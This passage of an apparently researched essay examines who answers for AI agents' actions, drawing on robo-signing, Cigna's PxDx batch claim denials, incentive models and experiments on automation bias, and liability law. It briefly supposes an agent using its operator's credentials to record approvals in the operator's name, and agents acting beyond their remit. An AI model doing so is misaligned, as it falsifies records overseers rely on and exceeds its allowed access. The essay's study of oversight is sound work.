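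The banks paid most of the money. In February 2012, five of the largest mortgage servicers, including Ally, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as lower loan balances. The settlement covered other abuses as well as false affidavits, so the full $25 billion can't be attributed to robo-signing.

### Lorraine Brown and DocX

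DocX prepared mortgage documents for loan servicers and filed them with county property offices. Its clients had authorised only certain employees to sign. On orders from Lorraine Brown, the chief executive, and others, different employees signed in those people's names, and notaries certified the signatures as genuine. The scheme produced more than a million documents with forged or false signatures, and Brown received a five-year federal prison sentence, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Executive at Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. Sentenced to Five Years*. National Mortgage Professional's *Former DocX President Faces Jail Time in Robo-Signing Probe* (2012) reports that Missouri's attorney general said DocX had a policy of "surrogate signing".

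DocX also hired temporary workers as signers because they were cheaper, and some signed thousands of documents a day. At 2,000 a day, each signature would have taken no more than 14 seconds. Brown admitted that she did this to increase profits and that courts, title insurers and homeowners relied on the documents as genuine.

Besides her federal sentence, Brown agreed to two to three years in prison in Missouri for forgery, perjury and making a false declaration. A Michigan judge sentenced her to 40 months to 20 years for racketeering, according to WFNT's *Fmr Mortgage Processor President to Serve 40 Months to 20 Years*. DocX's parent company agreed to pay $35 million in criminal penalties and forfeiture, according to the US Department of Justice's *Florida-Based Lender Processing Services Inc. to Pay $35 Million*.

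Brown was not a moral crumple zone, since she ran the company, knew about the false signatures and could have stopped them. The temporary workers are harder to judge, because they had little power and may not have known which documents DocX was authorised to sign. An employee who signed a colleague's name had less excuse, because that is a deliberate act.

### Cigna's PxDx system

Doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed refusals of claims in their own names, though not under oath. They used a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, which had been in use for more than a decade when the newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on it in 2023. Cigna made a list of tests and procedures and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software compared incoming claims with the list. If a treatment didn't match the patient's diagnosis, the software marked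 the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, a doctor employed to review claims. Former employees said that these doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds per claim.

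An internal spreadsheet listed how many claims each doctor had handled. Cheryl Dopke refused 121,000 claims in two months, Richard Capek more than 80,000 and Paul Rossi more than 63,000. If these figures cover the same two months as the overall total, these three doctors signed most of the refusals. Dopke's refusals would have taken her about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending three minutes on each of them would have required 18 doctors working full-time for the two months.

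The table shows the most time each signer could have spent per signature if they had worked 21 eight-hour days a month and done nothing else.

| Signer | Signatures | Maximum time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Stephan, GMAC | 10,000 a month | 60 seconds |
| A temporary worker at DocX | 2,000 a day (assumed from "thousands") | 14 seconds |
| Paul Rossi, Cigna | 63,000 in two months | 19 seconds |
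| Richard Capek, Cigna | 80,000 in two months | 15 seconds |
| Cheryl Dopke, Cigna | 121,000 in two months | 10 seconds |

Cigna had a financial reason to keep the reviews short. Refusing a claim in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so for cheap tests it had been easier to pay. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, said that reviewing every refusal by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, and it did so after estimating that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal.

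One of the claims Dopke refused was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, is a doctor, and the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer ruled in van Terheyden's favour seven months after the test. A longer first review might have caught the mistake, but the second doctor referred to the records and still got it wrong. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal PxDx refusals, so it would rarely have learned of errors through appeals.

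### Cigna's answer and the lawsuit

Cigna told ProPublica it had created PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings", by automatically approving those with the right diagnosis codes. It also said the system didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews happened after treatment. In its formal answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether some services were medically necessary. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna says its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another.

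If the codes are enough to decide a claim, a quick decision is defensible, but a doctor's signature adds very little. Muney thought PxDx simply identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse. The patients say Cigna had promised them a doctor's judgement.

In 2023, the patients sued two Cigna companies but none of the doctors. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed their claim for unpaid benefits. He found that, for three of the six plaintiffs, the insurance claims hadn't gone through PxDx. The other three plaintiffs could continue to argue that Cigna had breached its duties under their benefit plans. He also let a claim proceed under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or a competent health professional to refuse care as medically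 unnecessary.

Under the plans, a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because doctors used the system. Judge Drozd rejected a reading that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On the California claim, he added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly couldn't even oversee the algorithm. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

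By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked to have until 15 March 2027 to finish their written arguments on whether the case could proceed as a class action. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar class action, *Snyder*, is under way in Connecticut.

Whether the doctors were victims or participants depends partly on whose account of their work is true. If Cigna is right, they made a brief but genuine check and may have done nothing wrong. If the former employees are right, the doctors took part in something they should have known from their training was not a medical review. They had some excuse, since a former official said that Cigna's legal department had approved the idea, and the company sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

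Slowing down could also be risky. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna medical director who reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for refusal or were unsure about. In one, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient, and Day corrected the mistake. She finished fewer cases than many of her colleagues, and says that in late 2020 her bosses told her to work faster or she might lose her job. Her account concerns individual reviews, not PxDx batches, but it suggests that a Cigna doctor could insist on reading the file and might be punished for it.

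### False statements and missed errors

GMAC's defence confuses making a false statement with missing an error. Even if all the loan figures had been right, Stephan's affidavits would have been false, because he had sworn that he knew the figures were right when he did not. An employee who checked the records carefully and misread a balance would have made an honest mistake. The same distinction applies to a supervisor of AI agents, who misses an error by reading a proposed change and overlooking a faulty line, but makes a false statement by recording "I have reviewed this change" without opening it, even if the change is perfect.

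Lack of time can excuse a missed error, since someone with one minute per file can't be expected to notice much. It is a much weaker excuse for a false statement about one's own work, because signers know whether they opened the file, and lack of time doesn't stop them from saying they didn't. They may lose their job for refusing to sign, which is a good reason to blame them less and their employer more. But they can still refuse, whereas no amount of effort would have let Stephan properly review 10,000 cases a month.

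Some sign-offs fall between these two. A supervisor who signs "this change is safe" without looking doesn't know the statement is false, but does know they have no basis for it. That is closer to Stephan's conduct than to an honest mistake, because anyone reading the signature would assume the supervisor had a basis. The word "reviewed" can also be ambiguous. Cigna says its doctors reviewed the codes and the policy, while its critics think a review must include the patient's file.

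The wording of an approval therefore matters a great deal for someone who approves agents' work in bulk. Suppose a supervisor properly reviews 120 of 2,000 actions but clicks "reviewed and approved" on all of them. If 1 percent of the actions are faulty, about 19 of the 1,880 unreviewed ones will be faulty, but the supervisor's claim to have reviewed them is false for all 1,880. An investigator could prove that from the approval times alone, without finding a faulty action. At Cigna, reporters got their evidence from the company's own records of its doctors' work.

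In an honest record, the supervisor would state that they reviewed 120 actions and that the other 1,880 went ahead after automatic checks. If one of those 1,880 caused harm, the supervisor would have been truthful about not reviewing it, and the investigator could ask who had decided that 120 reviews were enough. The supervisor might still deserve blame if they made that decision or knew the automatic checks were poor.

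Agents could also repeat DocX's surrogate signing without temporary workers. An agent that runs with its operator's credentials, as Kiro reportedly did at Amazon, might be able to record an approval in the operator's name. The operator is responsible for a false record if they told the agent to do this, but has made no statement if the agent did it unprompted. An investigator can tell the difference only if the log shows who or what recorded the approval.

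## Whether personal answerability improves oversight

A truthful log shows an investigator which actions a supervisor reviewed, but it gives the supervisor no reason to review more of them or review them more carefully. Advocates of naming one person expect personal answerability to provide that reason. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), for example, advises firms to pair each agent with an "explicitly accountable human owner". The best case for doing so is that it stops everyone involved from disowning a failure, gives the people harmed someone to question, holds responsible someone who accepted the role and could have refused it, and rewards care.

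### Disowning, questions and consent

When many people have contributed to a failure, each can truthfully say that others were involved. Amazon hasn't said who configured the permissions behind the Kiro outage. Someone whose job was to know who set each agent's permissions could have told investigators straight away. But everyone else can still disown a failure by pointing to the person named in the register, unless that person has to trace the decisions that led to the failure and colleagues have to answer their questions.

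The people harmed also need an explanation, which a named person can't always give. Rejected customers could question the bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, but the bankers couldn't tell them why they had been rejected. A Cigna doctor who hadn't opened a patient's file couldn't have explained much either. A supervisor could explain an agent's action to a customer, even without having reviewed it, if the supervisor can look up what the agent did, what its instructions were and who approved its access. This is probably the strongest argument for naming someone, because it doesn't require one person to have watched everything.

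Consent depends on what the person knew and what they risked by refusing. An engineer who agreed to supervise ten agents hasn't agreed to supervise fifty. An employee under the kind of pressure that Debby Day described at Cigna can't easily refuse. Even freely given consent doesn't make customers safer. If a company pays someone an extra $50,000 a year to take the blame for whatever its agents do, and the person gladly accepts, the company may have treated that person fairly, but its customers are in as much danger as before.

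The claim that answerability rewards care is a prediction about how people will behave, so we can test it with some arithmetic and a few experiments.

### What a check is worth to the supervisor

Suppose a supervisor decides whether to check an action purely by what they stand to gain or lose. Let *p* be the chance that the action contains an error, *d* the detection rate, *L* the penalty the supervisor suffers for a missed error, and *c* the cost of a check in time and effort. The supervisor gains from checking only if

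p × d × L > c

Suppose a check costs the reviewer $2 and catches 80 percent of errors. If one action in 1,000 contains an error, the penalty for missing an error must exceed $2,500 to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. If only one action in 100,000 contains an error, the penalty must exceed $250,000.

These figures assume that the supervisor is held responsible for every missed error. If that happens for only one in ten, because the rest do no visible damage or nobody traces them, the penalty has to be ten times as large. The supervisor also acts on their own estimate of *p*, which may be too low. In the formula above, a supervisor who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are needs ten times the penalty before checking seems worthwhile. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* uses a game-theoretic model of an AI manufacturer and a user, and finds that making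 the user fully liable is the best rule only if users don't overestimate the AI's accuracy.

Sometimes the supervisor is right not to check. We can use the same formula to decide whether a check is worth making if *L* stands for the total harm an error does, whoever suffers it. At one error in 100,000, a $2 check is worthwhile only if the average error does more than $250,000 of damage, so an agent that drafts internal memos isn't worth checking. For an agent that can delete customers' databases, an error might cost $10 million, so each check would be worth $80. But a supervisor who could at worst lose a job worth $100,000 would value the same check at 80 cents, and wouldn't make it.

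A penalty large enough to motivate checks could ruin a supervisor who lacks the time to do them all. The supervisor described earlier can review 120 of a fleet's 2,000 consequential actions a day. If one action in 1,000 contains an error, about 1.9 errors a day would get past this person, nearly all of them in unreviewed actions. At $2,500 per error, the penalties would come to about $4,760 a day, and no sensible person would take the job. If the penalty applied only to errors in the 120 reviewed actions, a careful supervisor would lose about $60 a day on average and would have just as much reason to check those actions.

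### Why reliable AI is expensive to oversee

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call a version of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) set out its assumptions in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The employer can't observe a worker's effort in checking, so it ties pay to the accuracy of the finished work, and the worker rationally weighs that pay against the effort. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker can hand in its output unread and still earn almost full pay. To prevent this, the employer has to raise payments in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate.

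Yin and colleagues derive this as a special case of a more general result. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a worker who puts in effort *e* corrects its error with probability *q(e)*, so the finished work is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the AI makes one error in 1,000, going from no effort to perfect effort raises accuracy only from 99.9 to 100 percent, so pay that depends on accuracy hardly changes. If the worker is indifferent to risk and pay rises linearly with correct answers, expected pay must be at least some constant divided by *p*.

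More elaborate schemes, such as spot checks or bonuses for reaching a target, don't solve the problem if they depend only on accuracy. Yin and colleagues prove that the pay needed still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, although their lower bound for these schemes grows much more slowly than the one for straight-line pay. When errors fall from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the lower bound for straight-line pay rises a hundredfold, while the bound for all accuracy-based schemes rises by two-thirds for a worker indifferent to risk.

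Yin and colleagues assume that pay can't fall below zero, so their employer can reward but not fine. Personal penalties could get round the paradox, but they may be too large to collect. A bonus of $2,500 for every correct action would be far too expensive, because nearly every action is correct anyway. A $2,500 penalty for each missed error would cost a supervisor who never checks only $2.50 per action on average. But if errors became a hundred times rarer, the penalty would have to rise to $250,000 to keep that average the same, and that would be hard to collect from an employee. Dismissal, often the worst an employer can do, is no worse for the employee when the AI is more reliable, so it motivates less checking as errors become rarer.

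According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational organisation might respond by limiting its use of AI, dropping human oversight and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. There is some evidence that less reliable systems do keep people engaged. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and blindly followed its recommendations, while those with a worse AI were more alert and improved with practice.

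For a fleet of agents, though, using a worse AI would usually do more harm than good. An AI that makes one error in 1,000 actions makes errors a hundred times as often as one that makes one in 100,000. Even if the supervisor checked every action and caught 80 percent of the errors, twenty times as many would get through as with the better AI and no checking.

It makes more sense to concentrate the supervisor's work where errors are most likely. Wharton recommends AI with predictable weaknesses, so that people know when to look. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI was confident, and that the best policy was to automate those cases and give people the uncertain ones. Checking the riskiest actions also reduces the penalty needed. If the riskiest 6 percent of a fleet's actions contain half of all errors, and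 the overall error rate is one in 1,000, the rate among those actions is one in 120. The supervisor then needs a penalty of $300 to make a $2 check worthwhile, compared with $2,500 for actions chosen at random.

### Rewarding the check itself

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors. In a small share of tasks, the employer shows the worker a wrong AI output and pays a bonus if the worker corrects it. The reward for effort then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than on the AI's real error rate.

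Suppose a company plants errors in 5 percent of the actions it sends for review and pays the supervisor $50 for each one caught. A supervisor whose checks catch 80 percent of the planted errors earns $2 per check on average, which covers the cost of checking however rare real errors are. With 120 reviews a day, the company would plant six errors and pay about $240. The supervisor must not be able to recognise the planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI really made in the past. For agents, the company would also have to ensure that a planted action couldn't run even if the supervisor approved it. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on existing survey and protein data using a mathematical model of how workers respond, so it still needs a trial with real employees.

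A badly designed reward can distort behaviour instead. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) models a person who accepts an AI's answer unless their own chance of being right exceeds the AI's by more than the cost of effort divided by the amount at stake. If effort costs $2 and a right answer is worth $20 more than a wrong one, someone who would be right 90 percent of the time will accept the answer of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time. If the stake rises to $200, they will accept it only if the AI is right at least 89 percent of the time. Larger penalties reduce overreliance in this model, but can't eliminate it while effort has any cost.

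Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group earned money only for correct answers. For a second group, half of that money became a bonus for correctly classifying any image without the AI. A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved results, whereas people offered the flat bonus tended to pursue it even when that made them less accurate. Supervisors whose company rewards them for every action they reject could likewise pursue the reward and make less accurate decisions.

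### Do accountable people check more?

Long before AI agents existed, psychologists studied this question through **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. In a study Skitka reported in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events such as a gauge entering its red zone. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid still improved overall performance, from about 84 correct responses to 89.

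In 2000 Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. According to *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), the accountable participants less often overlooked problems that the automation had missed, and less often followed it when it was wrong. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60 or 80 percent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

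Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, however, found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more, but conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to do both. Pilots also answer for their aircraft every working day, so an experimenter's request may have added little. Naming a professional engineer in a register could have similarly little effect.

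These experiments are encouraging about accountability, but less so about fleets. An aid that is wrong two times in five gives an accountable person many errors to find, and the formula predicts that penalties should work when errors are that common. No participant supervised a system that failed only once in 100,000 actions. Wilkins also points out that most such experiments had an authority figure present and were short, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. In Wilkins's own experiment, there was no authority figure, and half of the 40 participants were told to expect an interview after a computer game. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, but not on the participants' readiness to justify their decisions.

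When and to whom people have to answer may also matter. A 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know their audience's views. A named supervisor knows in advance that they will have to answer, but they often also know that their managers want the agents to keep working. Expecting to answer to those managers may therefore encourage the supervisor to approve.

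Making checks easier can improve oversight without any threat of blame. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In the formula, halving the effort a check takes has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

### Managers whose firms list AI as staff

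Wiles and colleagues studied accountability in work closer to a fleet supervisor's. They surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 857 of whom took part in an experiment about a week later. These managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing errors. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, others that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had written them.

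Among the 813 managers in the analysis, calling the AI an employee made no significant difference on average. It made a difference only for managers whose firms already listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, which 23 percent of those surveyed reported. In that group, the "employee" label reduced review accuracy by about 16 percent, from 44 points out of 100 to 37. The score combines the share of errors caught with the share of objections that were correct. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues reported in their article on the research that the label led managers to catch fewer errors and to shift accountability to the AI, but the working paper shows that neither effect applies to managers in general.

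The result fits the idea that people check less when they feel less answerable, but it is weak evidence for it. Wiles and colleagues changed the label but not the consequences, so the label could have affected attention and accountability separately. If the survey's 23 percent also holds for the 813, only about 60 managers in the affected group saw each version. Firms that put AI on their organization charts may also differ from others in ways that affect the result, although the researchers found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern.

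The label also raised the share of managers in the affected group who asked for a second review, from 50 to 72 percent, even though an unnecessary request cost them money. Their requests also matched their performance better. They tended to ask when they had missed most of the errors, as a struggling supervisor should, which suggests they weren't just trying to spread the blame.

The advice to name an accountable owner remains untested because managers signed off the documents in every version of the study. Even managers who believed they had used an AI tool and assigned themselves 59 out of 100 points of accountability caught only about 41 percent of the errors.

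### Feeling responsible

An organisation can make supervisors feel responsible without giving them much to decide. For *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of them available. The right action was always available except in the last emergency, when every action led to a crash.

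Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. Those with two didn't differ significantly from those with four or six. All participants could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

An approval screen also has two options, approve and reject. If the finding carries over, those two buttons may be enough to make a supervisor feel responsible for an agent's action, even if the supervisor has no information to help choose between them. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such pseudo-choices. Their experiment measured how responsible people felt, but not whether feeling responsible made them more careful. The participants who felt least responsible made the best decisions, because the AI had already removed every wrong option.

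### Care or paperwork

A supervisor can avoid a penalty by catching errors or by becoming harder to blame for the ones they miss. Suppose that ticking a box marked "risk considered" takes 10 cents' worth of time and reduces the chance of a penalty by a fifth. If one in 1,000 decisions contains an error, ticking the box is worthwhile when the penalty exceeds $500. Once the box is ticked, a $2 check is worthwhile only when the penalty exceeds $2,500. A penalty between those amounts gives the supervisor a reason to tick the box but not to check. With one error in 100,000, the range is $50,000 to $250,000, which includes a year's salary for many engineers. These numbers are invented, but the problem will arise wherever a form protects the supervisor and costs much less than a check.

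Organisations can narrow that range by crediting a form only when there is evidence of the check behind it, such as a planted error the supervisor caught or a written reason that matches the agent's log. They can also judge supervisors on how they reviewed the actions assigned to them, whether or not harm followed. Answerability is most likely to improve oversight under those conditions, provided the supervisor has enough time, can stop an agent without risking their job, and reviews actions in which errors are reasonably common. Having authority may itself motivate supervisors. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* cites earlier research in which employees with the power to decide worked harder to gather the information they needed.

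If answerability doesn't lead to more checking, it may do harm by reducing the pressure on developers to make the AI accurate. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) presents a model in which developers invest in accuracy only because they may have to pay for the damage their systems cause. In the model, moving that cost to the user can be desirable only if it makes the user monitor the AI. Once the AI is accurate enough, the best policy in the model is to drop supervision and hold the developer liable. The model's user also decides whether to take the risk and keeps any profit. A named employee often does neither, which weakens the case for making that employee bear the cost.

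## What the named person can be held liable for

Suppose a firm uses fifty AI agents to pay bills for other businesses. Its payments manager, the named person, has signed a standing approval that lets the agents pay any listed supplier up to €500,000 without asking her. A fraudster posing as one of those suppliers emails new bank details, and an agent updates the record and pays €400,000 of a customer's money into the fraudster's account. The manager never sees the payment, and the fraudster's account is empty by the time the real supplier asks for its money.

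Several people could now act against her, or against her employer because of her.

| Claim or penalty | Who can bring it | What they must prove | Who normally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | A public prosecutor | Usually dishonesty or knowledge, if the only harm is lost money | The person convicted |
| Negligence claim against the manager | The customer | She owed the customer a duty of care, broke it and so caused the loss | The firm or its insurer |
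| Claim against the firm | The customer | The firm broke its contract, or the firm or an employee was negligent | The firm or its insurer |
| Employer's claim against the manager | The firm, or an insurer in its name | She failed to work with reasonable care and so caused the loss | The firm, because it seldom sues |
| Dismissal or discipline | The firm | In many countries a fair reason; in most US states nothing | The manager, in lost earnings |
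| Professional sanction | A regulator or a court | She broke a rule of her profession | The manager, sometimes with her firm |

### Criminal charges

Losing someone's money through carelessness is rarely a crime. Fraud requires dishonesty, so a prosecutor would have to show that the manager was working with the fraudster or at least knew about the fraud. Criminal negligence, which American law usually defines as a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take, matters mainly when somebody is hurt or killed. The Skyguide employees were convicted of negligent homicide after Überlingen, and Uber's safety driver was originally charged with it. A supervisor whose agents set radiation doses therefore faces a much greater risk of prosecution than one whose agents pay invoices.

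An agent may also do something that would be a crime if a person did it, such as breaking into a computer system. According to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that in such cases there might be nobody who "could be liable under current law". That protects the supervisor but doesn't help the victim. A Senate bill and a draft House bill would both put liability on developers.

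The manager is in more danger from what she does after the payment. If she alters the log, or tells the customer that she checked the bank details herself, she has done something deliberate that a prosecutor can prove.

### Two security chiefs

Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer in November 2016, when hackers told the company they had taken its data, which included records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the agency days before. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for people who report security flaws. They signed agreements falsely stating that they hadn't taken any data. Uber didn't tell the FTC or the public about the new breach for a year.

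In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in 2023 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time of the payment, had known about it, but prosecutors did not charge him. They also agreed not to prosecute Uber, which admitted what had happened and cooperated.

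Tim Brown ran information security at SolarWinds. In 2020, hackers used the company's network management software to get into US government agencies and many companies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Brown and SolarWinds for fraud in October 2023. It alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security, partly through a website statement that described good practices while employees were discussing serious weaknesses internally. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claim about the website statement to continue. The SEC dropped that claim in November 2025, after Brown had been a defendant for two years, so no court ever found that he had done anything wrong.

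The authorities accused Sullivan of hiding a breach and Brown of falsely describing his company's defences, not simply of failing to stop an attack. Each man's job had put him in a position to mislead people. Sullivan was dealing with the regulator, and investors could take Brown's account of security seriously because he was in charge of it.

A person named for a fleet is likely to be asked for similar statements. If the payments firm's website promises that a human checks every large payment, and the manager supplied that sentence while knowing about the standing approval, she could be in serious legal trouble even if no payment went wrong. But both men were senior and both cases were American, so the cases are weak evidence of how a prosecutor would treat an ordinary employee who told the truth.

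### The customer's claim

The customer would normally sue the firm, which made the contract and has more money than the named person. If the firm promised to pay the customer's suppliers and paid a fraudster instead, the customer may not have to prove that any particular person was careless.

Suing the manager would be harder. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the usual elements of negligence in English law as a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a resulting loss. The duty is the main obstacle, because English courts seldom make someone liable in negligence for purely financial loss unless that person took on responsibility towards the claimant. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a managing director was not personally liable for his company's bad advice, because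 the claimants had dealt with the company and he had given them no personal undertaking. Germany's general negligence rule protects bodies and property but not money as such, so the customer would probably fail there too.

Signing off work can make an employee personally liable for it. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), an employed surveyor inspected a house for a mortgage lender and signed the valuation. The buyer relied on it and later found defects. By then the owner of the surveyor's firm was bankrupt and the firm's insurance had gone, so she sued the surveyor. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that he was personally liable, because he had signed as a professional and knew she would rely on his judgement. The payments firm's customer has probably never heard of the payments manager. But if the firm advertised the manager by name as a qualified accountant who personally approved each payment,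 her position would be closer to the surveyor's.

**Vicarious liability**, an employer's duty to pay for wrongs its employees commit in their work, normally spares the employee from paying. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that covers how vicarious liability works with AI. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI tool does, because the tool isn't a person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee's wrong.

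This gives the customer's lawyers a reason to blame the manager even if they don't want money from her. If they can't rely on the contract or show that the firm itself was negligent, they have to show that an employee was, and her name is on the approval. The firm has the opposite interest, at least during the lawsuit, because showing that she acted reasonably helps its own defence. It may still blame her when it decides whether to keep employing her.

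The statement isn't binding. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* notes that few AI liability cases have reached the courts, so there are few decisions to test the statement against. The overall theme of Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) is that established principles of English law can deal with AI harms without a special framework. That may be right, but those principles can still leave a lot of room for argument about what a reasonable supervisor does.

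### What counts as reasonable care

American courts sometimes use the Learned Hand formula, named after the judge who proposed it. A person is negligent if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose the firm receives 200 requests a year to change a supplier's bank details. Phoning the supplier on a number already on file costs €10 per request, or €2,000 a year. Without the calls, the firm has a 2 percent chance each year of losing €400,000 to fraud, an expected loss of €8,000 a year. If the calls would prevent nearly all such frauds, not making them is negligent by this formula.

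Spending three minutes reviewing each of the 2,000 consequential actions in the earlier example, however, would take 100 hours a day. At €50 an hour, that would cost €5,000 a day and more than €1 million a year. Nobody is negligent for declining to spend that much to avoid an expected loss of €8,000, although the reviews might also catch other errors.

The formula shows which precaution was missing but not who should have taken it. If the manager could have required the phone calls, she shares the fault. If the finance director wrote the payment procedure and the manager had no power to change it, the fault is mostly the director's or the firm's.

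In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin worries that the burden of oversight becomes practically infinite when an AI can detect things that a person can't. For example, a doctor can't verify a tumour that only the software can see. Htin argues that requiring people to do what they can't reliably do amounts to requiring them to break their duty, and so turns them into liability sponges. He would hold an organisation negligent if it put a person in charge without designing the work around what people can notice. When an AI causes harm that nobody can explain, he would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risks.

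Htin's argument is stronger as a prediction about juries than as a statement of the law. Negligence law compares a person with a reasonable person in the same position, so in principle someone isn't negligent for failing at an impossible task, and Htin acknowledges that some people would draw that conclusion. In practice, a jury may pay little attention to the other 1,999 actions that day. A supervisor might also be careless in agreeing to run a fleet she knew she couldn't oversee. No court has yet decided what reasonable care means for someone in her position.

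### When an employer sues its employee

Once the firm has repaid its customer, it could try to recover the €400,000 from the manager. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The father won damages from the employer, whose insurer paid and then sued the son in the employer's name. The House of Lords held by three to two that every employee promises to work with reasonable care and that the son had to reimburse the payment.

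The decision was unpopular, and British insurers agreed among themselves not to pursue employees in this way unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. The agreement does not cover employers, who can still sue on their own account.

Peebles Media Group, a Glasgow company, sued an employee after a fraud very similar to the invented one. According to Lord Summers (2019), in *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly*, Reilly was a credit controller whose main job was to chase debts. In October 2015, as her managing director left for a holiday in Tenerife, emails in the director's name began asking for urgent payments. Reilly took the first to her line manager, who paid it in about two minutes and clicked past the bank's fraud warning. The line manager then went on holiday too, and Reilly made the remaining payments alone with the manager's login details. The payments totalled £193,250.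 The bank recovered about £85,000, and Peebles sued Reilly for the other £107,984.

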